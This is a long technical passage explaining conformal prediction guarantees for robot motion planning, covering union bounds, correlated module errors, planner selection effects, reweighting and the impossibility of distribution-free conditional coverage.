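Suppose the robot predicts a region for a nurse's position at each of the next twenty time steps, and each region contains her true position with probability 95%. The probability that all twenty do could be anything from 0% to 95%. If all twenty regions miss in the same 5% of runs, the other 95% of runs have no misses. If misses are independent across time steps, only $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ of runs have none. If every run has exactly one miss, at a step chosen uniformly at random, each step still has 95% coverage but no run is free of misses.

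Without knowing how the misses are related, engineers can add up the failure probabilities. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, which is called the union bound or Boole's inequality. With $T$ steps and a miscoverage level of $\alpha_t$ at step $t$,

$$P(\text{no miss in the whole run}) \ge 1 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t .$$

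Twenty steps at 95% give $1 - 20 \times 0.05 = 0$, which is no guarantee, while 99.5% per step gives $1 - 20 \times 0.005 = 0.90$. But a 99.5% region needs at least 199 calibration runs, compared with 9 for a 90% region, and its radius depends on the few largest errors in those runs.

The steps do not need equal shares of the failure probability. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses the bound in a planner that gives each place and time its own confidence of being safe. Ten steps at 99.9% confidence and ten at 99.1% also add up to a 10% failure probability, so a robot can accept more risk in a doorway if it takes less in the open corridor.

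*Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which describes a controller for a robot that balances on a ball, guarantees its regions only for each step of the planning horizon separately. Covering all $N$ steps together would mean calibrating each one at $\alpha/N$, which would make the radii larger.

In their 2022 planner, Lindemann and colleagues calibrated for the whole run. For twenty steps and a 95% target, they allowed a miss probability of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 at each step, or 99.75% coverage. All the regions contained the pedestrians in 498 of 500 test runs (99.6%), so the bound was cautious. Prediction errors tend to cluster, because when a pedestrian turns unexpectedly the predictions are wrong for several steps in a row, and adding the probabilities counts each of those misses separately. The group names this as a possible source of unnecessary caution to study in future.

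Their self-driving simulation also shows how much calibration data the method needs. Each 30-second drive had 60 planning steps, two per second. Since they had only 1,500 calibration runs, they divided the allowed 5% failure probability by 30 instead of 60. The failure probabilities over all 60 steps then add up to 10%, so the theory supports only 90% coverage for the full drive. At single steps, the regions contained the pedestrians 99.985% of the time, more than the 99.83% they were calibrated for.

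### Scoring the worst error of a run

The engineers can instead treat each whole run as one data point. They record 19 walks through the corridor and keep only the largest prediction error from each walk's twenty steps. By the same ranking argument as before, the 18th smallest of these 19 errors is a radius that covers the prediction error at every step of a new walk with probability 90%. They no longer need to divide α by the number of steps, and 9 recorded walks are enough for a finite margin.

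In this simple form the method wastes space at the start of a run. If the typical error is 5 cm one step ahead and 60 cm twenty steps ahead, the largest error nearly always comes from the end, and the robot has to leave at least that much room one step ahead too. Engineers can correct this by weighting the errors before taking the maximum:

$$s = \max_{t}\; w_t \,\| y_t - \hat{y}_t \| .$$

The radius at step $t$ is then $q/w_t$, so a small weight on late steps allows small radii early on. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) fits such a score to recorded data by optimisation, then sizes the regions in the usual way. In its simulations of a fighter aircraft and of pedestrians, the regions were smaller than those from the union bound. The gain was larger for the pedestrians, probably because their prediction errors had a longer tail.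 The union bound uses the $1-\alpha/T$ quantile of the errors at each step, which lies far out in such a tail, whereas the trajectory score uses only a $1-\alpha$ quantile. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses the same kind of score and calls the union bound the naive option.

Tabbara and colleagues apply the idea to safety. They first calibrate their safety filter's takeover rule on single states from recorded runs. Because the calibrated filter may lead the robot into different states from the recorded ones, they then collect new runs with it and score each run by its smallest safety margin. They use these scores for a second calibration, which therefore covers complete runs of the controller that will be deployed.

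A trajectory-level guarantee is still an average over runs. Lindemann and colleagues claim that, for a new run drawn from the same distribution as the calibration runs, the robot satisfies the constraint at every step with probability at least 95%. This assumes that pedestrians don't react to the robot and that the planner finds a solution at each step. Because the robot replans at every step, the proof uses only the prediction regions for the next step. They do not claim 95% for a particular run once it has begun. If the nurse has already changed direction twice, the remaining steps may be much less predictable than average, and the 95% does not account for this.

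*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) has the same limitation for planning tasks. It calibrates the gap between planned and actual trajectories, but its guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over randomly drawn planning tasks. A robot that reaches its goal safely in 95% of tasks may therefore do far worse in one unusually difficult building.

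### Calibrated modules with correlated errors

To predict where the nurse will be in three seconds, the robot may combine her position from one module with her velocity from another. Different teams often build and test these modules, and each team can show that its 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* (Baral, 2026) shows why the combined prediction can still be badly calibrated.

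Let $\epsilon_p$ and $\epsilon_v$ be the position and velocity errors, with standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_v$ and correlation $\rho$. The predicted position after $H$ seconds is the current position plus $H$ times the velocity, so its error is $\epsilon_p + H\epsilon_v$, with variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\epsilon_p + H\epsilon_v) = \sigma_p^2 + (H\sigma_v)^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_p\,(H\sigma_v) .$$

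Neither team can detect the last term in its own tests, and software that treats the errors as independent omits it. With Baral's values, $\sigma_p = 0.30$ m, $\sigma_v = 0.20$ m/s and $H = 3$ s, the variance assuming independence is $0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45$ m², which gives a standard deviation of 0.67 m. If $\rho = 0.9$, the omitted term adds 0.324 m² to the variance, and the true standard deviation is 0.88 m.

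For normally distributed errors, the software's 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.67 = 1.31 m to each side. That is only 1.49 true standard deviations, so the interval covers about 86.5% of errors. If $\rho = -0.9$, the errors partly cancel, and the same interval covers 99.98%. Each module reports the same uncertainty in both cases, so no rule that uses only these reported values can give the correct combined uncertainty in both.

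Such a correlation can easily arise when both modules use the same camera. If the velocity module compares successive positions, a reading that places the nurse too far ahead also makes her appear to move faster than she does.

Baral tested the consequences in a simulation where a robot has to cross an obstacle's path. Every 0.2 seconds it combines the two estimates and drives on only if the predicted collision risk is below 5%. Each setting had 30,000 trials. The table compares four ways of combining the errors:

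| Assumption about the errors | Coverage at ρ = 0.9 | Collisions per 10,000 | Steps spent waiting | Coverage at ρ = −0.9 | Collisions per 10,000 | Steps spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 86.46% | 39.7 | 12.4 | 99.98% | 1.7 | 10.9 |
| True correlation known | 95.00% | 8.7 | 14.9 | 94.98% | 164.0 | 6.7 |
| Correlation estimated from 1,000 samples | 95.25% | 7.7 | 15.4 | 95.18% | 160.3 | 6.7 |
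| Worst possible correlation | 95.50% | 7.3 | 15.2 | 100.00% | 0.0 | 14.3 |

With positive correlation, the robot had 39.7 collisions per 10,000 trials when it assumed independence and 8.7 when it used the true correlation. With negative correlation, however, the robot using the true correlation collided almost a hundred times as often as the one assuming independence, because it waited less and used more of the 5% risk that its planner allowed. Correct calibration therefore makes the risk estimate accurate, but the number of collisions still depends on the planner's risk threshold. In a separate set of trials with positive correlation, lowering the threshold from 5% to 1% reduced collisions per 10,000 trials from 11.7 to 1.7 with the true correlation, and from 43.3 to 12.3 under the independence assumption.

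This small simulation has two modules, normally distributed errors and a very strong correlation that Baral chose rather than measured. It shows how the problem arises, but Baral does not claim that it shows how often it occurs in real robots.

The most direct fix is to record both modules' errors at the same moments and estimate their joint covariance. With 250 such samples, coverage was within two percentage points of 95% in more than 92% of repetitions, and with 1,000 samples in nearly all. If the teams have no joint data, the software can assume the worst possible correlation, which gives a standard deviation of $\sigma_p + H\sigma_v$, here 0.90 m. This protects the robot under positive correlation but makes it wait about twice as long as necessary under negative correlation. If a team can justify an upper limit on the correlation, the planner can use that limit instead. A limit of 0.5,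 for example, gives a standard deviation of at most 0.79 m.

Conformal margins can give a similar worst-case bound without assuming normal errors. If the position margin $q_p$ and the velocity margin $q_v$ each hold with probability 97.5%, then by the union bound both hold with probability at least 95%, whatever the correlation between the errors. When both hold, the future position error is at most $q_p + Hq_v$.

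Baral also suggests calibrating the final prediction, or even the predicted collision risk, instead of its components. For the nurse, this means measuring how far she was from her predicted position after three seconds and computing one margin from those errors, which already include the effect of any correlation. The simulation did not test this.

*System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, by Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), works backward from a requirement on the whole system to a requirement on one module. The system requirement is that the cost of its decision exceeds a chosen limit with probability less than α. The group derives what the module's uncertainty estimate has to satisfy from this requirement and from data on how later modules use the estimate. They applied the method to a self-driving system and to one that detects obstructions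 on airport runways. On this view, whether an uncertainty estimate is good enough depends on the software that acts on it, so a team cannot fully validate the estimate before it knows which planner will use it.

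## How a planner's own choices weaken the guarantee

The 90% guarantee on the hospital robot's braking margin assumes that the next stop is a random draw from the same mixture as the calibration stops. But the planner chooses the command with the best predicted outcome among those that look safe, and some predictions look good only because the model underestimates the command's risk.

Suppose a planner compares ten manoeuvres that all need the same true braking distance. The model's errors on them are independent, and each manoeuvre has a 10% chance of overshooting its margin. The planner picks the manoeuvre with the shortest predicted distance, which is the one the model underestimates most. That manoeuvre stays within its margin only if all ten do, which has probability $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$. The chosen manoeuvre therefore overshoots about two times out of three, even though the margin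 is correct for each manoeuvre taken separately. The guarantee weakens less if the errors are strongly correlated or if one manoeuvre is clearly better than the rest.

The planner's choice doesn't weaken the guarantee when the prediction error doesn't depend on it. If the nurse in the corridor walks the same way whatever the robot does, the plan doesn't affect whether her prediction region contains her. When the region contains her, every plan that avoids it is safe. This is why the pedestrian planner of Lindemann and colleagues needed the assumption that people don't react to the robot. When the robot brakes, however, the prediction error depends on the speed and floor that the planner picks.

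For such cases the relevant quantity is the selected risk, the probability that the decision a planner or optimiser returns violates the true constraint.

### Exact coverage with any selected risk

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that coverage at random points puts no limit on the selected risk. The proof uses a unit square, whose coordinates can represent a robot's chosen speed $v$ and the floor's slipperiness $u$, both between 0 and 1.

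1. **The true constraint.** A choice is safe if $h(u,v) = u + v - 1 \le 0$, so the robot may drive fast only where the floor is not slippery.
2. **The learned model.** It leaves out the floor and predicts $\hat h(u,v) = v - 1$. It therefore underestimates $h$ by exactly $u$.
3. **The margin.** The calibration points are spread uniformly over the square, so the errors are uniform between 0 and 1. For a 90% target the margin $q$ comes out near 0.9.
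4. **The allowed choices.** The planner accepts every point with $\hat h + q \le 0$, which means any floor at a speed of at most $1-q$.
5. **The objective.** The planner minimises $\beta u - v$. This always rewards speed, so it picks $v = 1-q$. If β is positive it also picks the driest floor, $u = 0$. If β is negative, perhaps because the mopped corridor is shorter, it picks the most slippery floor, $u = 1$.
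6. **The result.** At the chosen point the true constraint equals $u + (1-q) - 1 = u - q$. On the driest floor this is $-q$, which is safe. On the most slippery floor it is $1-q$, which is above zero and therefore unsafe.

The selected risk equals the share of tasks in which β is negative. That share can be anything from 0% to 100%, while coverage at random points stays at 90%. Raising the target to 99% moves $q$ to about 0.99, which makes each violation smaller but no less frequent. More calibration data doesn't help either, because it only estimates $q$ more precisely.

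The model in this example always errs on the dangerous side, but the result doesn't depend on that. Thind and colleagues replace the model with the best least-squares fit, $v - \tfrac12$, whose errors average zero, and the selected risk can still take any value. A planner's choices can also make the robot safer by bringing the selected risk below the stated α.

The α/p bound for rare groups leads to the same conclusion, since a random point has probability zero of landing exactly on the corner of the square that the planner picks.

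### Coverage at the decisions an optimiser returns

The square shows what can happen, and Thind and colleagues also measured how large the effect is in three problems from engineering optimisation, not robotics: a methane reactor that must produce enough benzene, a chemical plant with a minimum product flow, and a water network that needs enough pressure at every junction. In each, a solver uses a learned model in place of a slow simulator to find the cheapest design predicted to meet the requirement with a safety margin. The simulator then checks that design.

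In 30 runs on the reactor and the plant, margins with a 90% target covered between 89.5% and 99% of random inputs. But at the decisions the solver returned, coverage was below 90% in 26 of the runs and was as low as 17%.

Most of the loss in coverage came from the solver's choice, rather than from the model being bad near the limit of what is allowed, where solvers tend to end up. The group tested this by measuring coverage at random points about as close to the limit as the returned decisions. In almost every run where they found such points, coverage was 12 to 70 percentage points higher there than at the returned decisions. In another test, they added a growing penalty that pulled the solver towards a safe point, and coverage at the returned decisions rose to 100% in 28 of the 30 runs.

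A stricter target of α = 0.01 helped only partly. One of the two kinds of model finally covered its returned decisions, but the designs were 20% to 26% worse on the objective than at α = 0.1. The other kind, a neural network, still fell short of its target by 3 to 23 points.

The group also counted how often the returned design failed in the simulator. On the reactor it failed for 48.8% of objectives without a margin and 48.5% with one, and the figures for the other two problems changed almost as little. This comparison is weak evidence about the value of a margin, because the models were trained to be pessimistic. As a result, the conformal margin on the plant was close to zero, and in two of the 15 runs it was slightly negative. A margin of that size could not have prevented many failures, although it did cover about 90% of random inputs, as guaranteed.

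### Reweighting by likelihood ratios

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) named this kind of dependence feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. They studied protein design, where a model trained on measured proteins proposes new ones to test, and they mention autonomous driving as another example. In feedback covariate shift, a random data set determines a new distribution of situations, and the test situation is drawn from that distribution. The relation between a situation and its outcome stays the same. For example, a robot might drive on wet floors more often than before, though the floors are just as slippery.

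If both distributions are known, engineers can correct for the difference by giving each calibration error the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\tilde p(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p$ is the density of situations in the calibration data and $\tilde p$ the density under the planner. The margin is then the 90% quantile of the weighted errors. The new situation also gets a weight, and since its error is unknown, the calculation treats that error as infinitely large.

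Suppose the mopped corridor is shorter, so the planner raises the share of wet stops from 10% to 30%. A wet stop then has weight 0.3/0.1 = 3 and a dry stop 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. Suppose also that two of the 19 calibration stops were wet and had the two largest errors, 12.0 and 17.5 cm. For a new stop on a dry floor, the errors up to 12.0 cm account for 81% of the total weight and those up to 17.5 cm for 96%, so the margin rises from 12.0 to 17.5 cm. For a new stop on a wet floor, all 19 errors account for only 86.5% of the weight. The margin is then infinite, which means two wet calibration stops are too few for a robot that will often drive on wet floors.

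This example treats the 30% as fixed in advance. With feedback, the share depends on the data, because different calibration errors would have led to a different margin and different routes. Fannjiang and colleagues therefore compute each weight as if that data point and the new one had swapped places. They prove that the resulting regions reach the target coverage on average, for any prediction method.

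The proof requires that the planner never give positive probability to situations that have probability zero in the calibration data, because the ratio would then divide by zero. A planner that minimises travel time can easily break this condition. If the robot must keep a predicted distance of at least 0.8 m from a bed, the quickest route often passes at exactly 0.8 m (the constraint is then called active), but a distance of exactly 0.8 m has probability zero among randomly collected positions.

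Thind and colleagues prove this in general for errors with a continuous distribution. When the constraint is active, every returned decision lies on the surface $\hat h(x) + q = 0$. Only countably many surfaces of this form can have positive probability in the calibration data, and a margin $q$ computed from continuous errors almost surely gives none of them. The returned decisions therefore lie in a set with probability zero under the calibration distribution, so no reweighting of the calibration data can represent them. Reweighting fails even if the constraint is active only some of the time. In their certification experiments, it was active at 64% of returned decisions on the reactor and 70% on the plant.

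The ratios do exist if the robot chooses from a short list of fixed commands and the calibration data contain all of them. They also exist if the planner adds some randomness to its choices, as long as the calibration data cover the same range.

### An independence assumption that cannot hold

Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, claim a guarantee for the solver's decisions despite this feedback. They acknowledge that solvers systematically exploit small errors in a learned constraint. Their method accepts a decision only if its whole prediction region lies inside the allowed set. They state that an accepted decision then satisfies the true constraint with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

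The claim depends on an assumption of conditional independence. Once it is known whether a decision truly satisfies the constraint, whether the method accepts it must not affect the chance that its region contains the true outcome. For decisions that violate the constraint, the proof uses this in the form

$$P(\text{covered} \mid \text{accepted, violating}) = P(\text{covered} \mid \text{violating}).$$

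Checking this requires no data. If the method accepts a decision, the region lies inside the allowed set. If that decision violates the constraint, the true outcome lies outside the allowed set and therefore outside the region, so the left side is zero. The right side is at least $1-\alpha$ by design, and Ovalle and colleagues measured it at 89.3% for the reactor with a 90% target. The two sides can match only if the method never accepts a violating decision, which makes the assumption stronger than the theorem's conclusion.

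Ovalle and colleagues say that their assumption could fail if the accepted decisions concentrate where coverage is poor, and that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. To support their assumption, they report coverage on 1,000 test points, but the solver did not choose those points, so the test does not show how the solver's choices affect coverage.

Even so, at least 90% of their returned decisions satisfied the true constraint in both the reactor problem and a food-basket problem, each tested on 100 objectives. Thind and colleagues tested the same reactor with a neural network, the same kind of margin and objectives drawn in the same way, but coverage at the returned decisions was below 90% in all five repetitions. The groups used different solvers and trained their networks differently, so neither result refutes the other. But the method's success in one setting can't be attributed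 to the theorem, and an engineer would have to test it again in the next.

### Viewpoints that the planner creates

The same feedback affects robots with learned perception. In 2024, *Perceive With Confidence* described it for the four-legged robot among chairs. Suppose engineers record what the robot sees on its usual paths and compute a margin from the detection errors. Once the planner uses that margin, the robot takes different paths and sees the chairs from new angles, where the detector may be worse. The recorded errors then no longer represent the robot's situation, and recomputing the margin from new recordings would change the paths again.

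The group's solution was to make the score independent of the path. They scored each simulated room by the smallest enlargement of the detected boxes that would enclose every visible chair from every viewpoint in the room. The margin is a high quantile of these scores. A margin large enough for a room works wherever the planner sends the robot in it. In practice, the group computed the scores from a fixed set of sampled positions, and the planner must keep the robot to those positions.

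This makes the margin large, but the blocked area shrinks as the robot moves. If the enlarged boxes enclose the chairs from every viewpoint, the overlap of all the boxes seen so far also encloses them, so the planner treats only that overlap as occupied.

The group then ran the physical robot through 30 arrangements of chairs with an allowed failure rate of 15%. The worst-case margin was just over 0.7 m, and the robot stayed safe in 90% of the trials. A margin computed from errors averaged over rooms and viewpoints was only 0.02 m. With that margin, the robot mistook part of a chair for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

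Only part of this difference comes from the planner's choices. A margin that holds at 85% of viewpoints would fail somewhere on most long paths even if the viewpoints were random, for the same reason that a guarantee per time step does not cover a whole run. But in a separate simulation, the group directly increased the shift in viewpoints, and collisions increased when the planner used the averaged margin but not when it used the worst-case margin.

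Thirty trials are also too few to confirm the 15% limit, because three failures in 30 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 27% (95% Clopper–Pearson interval). The real rooms held four to eight chairs, compared with one to five in the simulated test rooms, so they were not drawn from the calibration distribution. The method also assumes that obstacles stand still, so the guarantee does not cover a moving nurse.

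### Calibrating the choice itself

Protecting every possible choice is wasteful if the planner will make only one. We can instead let the planner choose first and measure the error of its choice. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) does this for self-driving cars. The planner generates 15 candidate trajectories for the next four seconds and selects one. The score is the clearance predicted for the selected trajectory minus the clearance measured afterwards, so a large score means that the planner overestimated the clearance. If $\hat m$ is the predicted clearance and $q$ is the conformal quantile of the scores, the certified clearance is $\hat m - q$.

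As in the calibration of whole runs, each drive session counts as one data point, scored by its worst error. As long as the whole procedure stays fixed and the sessions are exchangeable, the scores already include the effect of the planner's selection. If engineers change how the planner ranks its candidates, they have to calibrate again.

Chang and Ahmed tested this on 300 sessions from the nuPlan driving data, half for calibration and half for testing, with one planning decision per session. They compared a single forecast of the traffic with an average over the worst 10% of sampled forecasts. The table gives the correction $q$ at a 90% target and the share of trajectories with a certified clearance of at least zero. For the separate cities, they used 50 sessions for calibration and 50 for testing.

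| Sessions | Correction, single forecast | Certified | Correction, worst forecasts | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three cities | 1.43 m | 68.7% | 0.03 m | 87.3% |
| Boston | 0.66 m | 88% | 0.24 m | 90% |
| Pittsburgh | 0.15 m | 92% | 0.03 m | 90% |
| Singapore | 2.70 m | 60% | 0.02 m | 88% |

On the combined test set, the certified clearance was correct in 93.3% of sessions with the single forecast and 96.7% with the worst forecasts. The worst forecasts need a smaller correction because they already allow for much of what can go wrong. With the single forecast, the correction differs widely between cities, so a value pooled across cities is too small for Singapore and too large for Pittsburgh. Group margins address this kind of problem. However, a few large errors caused the high value for Singapore, and such a value is unstable with 50 sessions.

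The guarantee limits how often a trajectory is both certified and too close to something to 10% of all trajectories, so the error rate among certified trajectories can be higher. If the method certifies 87.3% of trajectories, up to 0.10/0.873 ≈ 11.5% of those could be wrong. If it certified only 20%, up to half of them could be. In the test, 2% of sessions had a false certificate.

Chang and Ahmed also measured clearance against the recorded movements of other road users, who could not react to the chosen trajectory. In a closed-loop simulation of 50 scenarios, they used the predicted clearance to override the original planner. The smallest clearance per scenario averaged 1.24 m, compared with 1.22 m for the original planner, a difference within the noise. That version used no conformal correction, and they claim no guarantee for it. A guarantee would require calibrating on complete drives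 with the final controller.

If the margin influences the planner's choice, as it does when the planner avoids everything inside its safety distance, engineers have to build the margin and test it on separate data. Thind and colleagues propose using some tasks to choose a margin, then keeping it fixed. They solve a fresh set of 300 tasks with that margin, check every returned decision in the simulator, and compute an upper confidence bound on the violation rate. With a 12% limit on the violation rate and a correction for testing 40 margins, a margin passes if at most 19 of the 300 decisions violate the constraint.

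When 30 of the margins were checked again on 200 new tasks each, the 22 that had passed earlier had violation rates of at most 5%, and the eight that had failed had rates between 13% and 20%. The same check on the hospital robot would mean keeping the margin and the planner unchanged, drawing delivery tasks at random, and counting how often the robot actually gets too close to something.

The method requires many checks. In the paper's example, a single margin takes 1,800, most of them used to choose its shape. The result also depends on the mixture of tasks. If 10% of the probability moves from tested tasks to other ones, the selected risk can rise from 12% to as much as 22%. This risk is still an average, so one kind of delivery may be much riskier than the rest.

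### Limiting the departure from a trusted policy

A hospital may have a controller with a good safety record and want to replace it with a faster one. It can use the old controller's data to determine how far the new one may depart from it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for doing this with policies that choose actions at random with known probabilities.

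Suppose the trusted policy $\pi_0$ takes the mopped corridor on 100 of 1,000 trips and has four near misses there, against two on the 900 dry trips. Its risk is 0.6%. A new policy $\pi$ would take the mopped corridor on 60% of trips. Weighting each old trip by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities,

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)},$$

gives an estimated risk of 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 0.22% ≈ 2.5%. If the hospital accepts at most 1%, the new policy is too risky as it stands. A cap of 2 on the ratio would allow the mopped corridor on at most 20% of trips, and the estimated risk would then be just under 1%.

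Prinster and colleagues start near the trusted policy and raise the cap step by step, stopping before the estimated risk, plus a correction for limited data, first exceeds the tolerance. If engineers instead estimated the risk for many different caps and kept the boldest policy that looked safe, they would repeat the planner's mistake by favouring policies whose estimated risk is too low by chance. The robot can follow the capped policy without retraining, by proposing actions and rejecting some of them at random.

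The cap also keeps the likelihood ratio from becoming infinite, which happens when a planner drives exactly at its constraint. But it prevents the robot from ever taking an action that the trusted policy never takes, even a safe one. The method is of little use with a controller that always returns the single best command, because such a controller doesn't spread probability over alternatives. The guarantee also requires the environment to stay the same when the policy changes, so it would no longer hold if a nurse walked differently around a faster robot.

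Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules. In the molecule experiments, a moderate limit on risk even improved the results, because the optimiser wasted fewer trials on molecules that could not be made. They did not test the method on robots. Near misses are rare there, and a few of them on wet floors would determine how high the cap could be set.

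## Why exact reliability in every situation cannot be guaranteed from data alone

Engineers can calibrate single predictions, whole runs or the planner's final decisions, but in each case the 90% holds only on average. The hospital robot approaching a wall needs conditional coverage, meaning at least 90% coverage on this floor, at this speed and with this load. Statisticians have proved that no method can guarantee this from data alone unless its prediction regions are too large to be useful.

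### The theorem

Lei and Wasserman proved an early version of this result in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). Vovk adapted their proof in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), and Barber, Candès and colleagues restated the result more briefly in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021). The requirement is conditional coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ for every distribution and almost every situation $x$, where "almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. "From data alone" means that the guarantee must hold for every distribution. The engineers assume that all stops are independent draws from one distribution, but they assume nothing about how floor, speed and braking distance are related.

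If a method meets this requirement, its region has infinite expected length at almost every $x$ that has probability zero by itself. When the robot measures speed on a continuous scale, every situation has probability zero by itself. For example, the next stop may well begin at a speed between 0.7 and 0.9 m/s, but the probability that it begins at exactly 0.8 m/s is zero. The theorem applies to any method, conformal or not, and to any finite amount of data.

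In Vovk's version, the region is infinitely long with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and this bound can't be raised to 1. Suppose that at each stop the software randomly returns a region containing every possible outcome 90% of the time and an empty region the other 10%. This method has exactly 90% coverage on every floor but is useless to the planner. In Lei and Wasserman's lemma the probability is 1, because their proof assumes that coverage holds for each calibration set separately, which rules out this kind of randomization.

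Similarly, when the prediction is a label, each possible label must be in the prediction set with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so a classifier with 1,000 classes and a 90% target would have to return at least 900 labels on average.

### Why the region has to be so large

The proof compares two worlds that the engineers cannot tell apart. Suppose they have recorded 1,000 stops and the robot is about to brake at 0.8 m/s.

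1. **Pick a narrow range of situations.** Since the exact situation has probability zero, there is always a range around it so narrow that only one stop in a million falls inside.
2. **Check the data.** The probability that all 1,000 recorded stops lie outside this range is $(1-10^{-6})^{1000}$, or about 99.9%.
3. **Imagine a second hospital.** It is identical to the first except inside the narrow range, where the braking distance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $R$ metres.
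4. **Apply the guarantee there.** The guarantee has to hold for every distribution, including this one. Inside the range, the region reaches 90% coverage only if it contains on average 90% of the distances from 0 to $R$.
5. **Return to the first hospital.** The two hospitals produce the same records except with a probability of about 0.1%. The method therefore has to return almost the same regions in both, so in the first hospital too the region contains on average at least 89.9% of the distances from 0 to $R$.
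6. **Increase $R$.** Nothing so far depended on its size. If $R$ is 1 km, the average region is at least 899 m long, and if $R$ is 1,000 km, at least 899 km. No finite length is enough for every $R$.

The argument still holds when the sliding distance is limited, as it is for any real robot. If the engineers assume that the robot always stops within the 40 m corridor, $R$ can be at most 40 m, and the average region is still about 36 m long.

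The second hospital is physically absurd, since no ordinary floor behaves normally at 0.79 and 0.81 m/s and wildly in between. But the engineers know this from physics and could not learn it from the 1,000 stops alone. Abrupt changes also happen. A tyre can grip at one speed and slip at a slightly higher one, and a floor changes suddenly from dry to wet at the edge of a puddle.

The argument does not apply to marginal coverage, because the narrow range hardly affects an average. Even if the region missed on every stop in that range, overall coverage would fall by only one in a million. *Bayes with No Shame* also notes that the theorem does not restrict marginal coverage.

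More data doesn't remove the problem either. With a million stops, the proof simply uses a range that contains one stop in a billion. Data do help if the engineers also assume that the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the situation. Lei and Wasserman prove that under such conditions the region approaches the ideal one as the number of recorded stops $n$ grows, with an error of order

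$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/(d+2+1/\beta)},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and β measures how smooth the outcome density is. They also show that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. With β = 1 and one feature, halving the error takes roughly $2^4 = 16$ times as much data, ignoring the logarithm. With six features it takes $2^9 = 512$ times as much.

### Coverage on every large enough set of situations

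Barber and colleagues therefore examined a weaker target. Instead of 90% coverage in each exact situation, they ask for 90% on average over every set of situations that is not too rare:

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} \in A\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } A \text{ with } P(X_{n+1} \in A) \ge \delta .$$

With δ = 1 this is marginal coverage, and as δ approaches zero it becomes conditional coverage. With δ = 0.05, it would hold for stops on wet floors, which make up 10% of all stops, and for any other set that makes up at least 5%. The engineers wouldn't have to name these sets in advance.

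Replacing α with αδ in an ordinary conformal margin keeps the miss rate at or below α in any set of situations with probability at least δ. This follows from the earlier α/p bound, which limits the miss rate in such a set to at most $\alpha\delta/\delta = \alpha$. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the marginal coverage target becomes $1 - 0.005$, or 99.5%.

A shared margin with 99.5% coverage can miss at most 0.5% of all stops. A 30 cm margin misses 10% of stops on wet floors, and those misses alone make up 1% of all stops. The shared margin must therefore be wider than 30 cm, even in dry corridors where 9 cm would be enough.

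It would be natural to look for a cleverer method that meets the target with smaller regions. Barber and colleagues prove that there is little to gain. Let $L_P(1-a)$ be the smallest average length that any region with marginal coverage $1-a$ could have if the distribution $P$ were fully known. If no exact situation has positive probability, every method that meets the relaxed target has an expected length of at least

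$$\inf_{0 \le c \le 1} \; \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\; L_P(1-c\alpha\delta) .$$

The number $c$ allows for methods that sometimes return an empty region and make the others wider. At $c = 1$ this does not happen, and the expression is $L_P(1-\alpha\delta)$, the length needed for 99.5% marginal coverage.

For normally distributed errors with the same spread everywhere, the minimum is at $c = 1$. The 90% margin is then 1.64 standard deviations and the 99.5% margin is 2.81, so the relaxed target makes every region at least 71% wider. The increase is larger for errors with a long tail; for a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the margin more than triples. The regions are wider even in a hospital where all floors grip equally well and the 90% margin already covers every group at 90%, because the method has to allow for hospitals where that isn't so.

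The reason is again that no exact situation repeats. Consider the 5% of stops where the robot slides furthest beyond the prediction. The relaxed target protects only sets of situations, not sets of outcomes, but each of these stops happened in its own exact situation, so the engineers could list those situations as a set. The data cannot show whether these slides were bad luck or whether the listed situations always produce them. The guarantee has to hold in both cases, so the region must contain at least 90% of these slides. Without gambling, it can then miss at most 10% of the worst 5%, or 0.5% of all stops.

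To make this exact, Barber and colleagues replace the real distribution with a long list of $M$ examples drawn from it on each side of the dividing line. If we sample $n$ stops from such a list, the probability of a repeat is at most $n^2/M$. If the list is long enough, the sample looks just like one from the real distribution, even though each situation on the list has only one outcome.

In the lecture slides *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Candès (2023) summarises the result as a marginal coverage of at least $1-\alpha\delta$ for any region that meets the relaxed target. This is too strong if regions may be randomised, since the everything-or-nothing region meets the target with marginal coverage of only 90%.

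The bound also depends on requiring the guarantee for every possible set of situations. Barber and colleagues show that engineers can do better with a simpler collection of sets, such as all balls of similar situations. They measure a collection's complexity by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its sets can divide in every possible way. Balls in a space of three features have a VC dimension of 4. The paper's adapted conformal method gives nearly the best regions of its type when the VC dimension is well below $\delta n/\log n$, which is about 54 for 10,000 calibration stops and δ = 0.05. The theorem does not specify its constants, so these figures show only the rough scale, not how many stops engineers need to record.

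### What an average says about single situations

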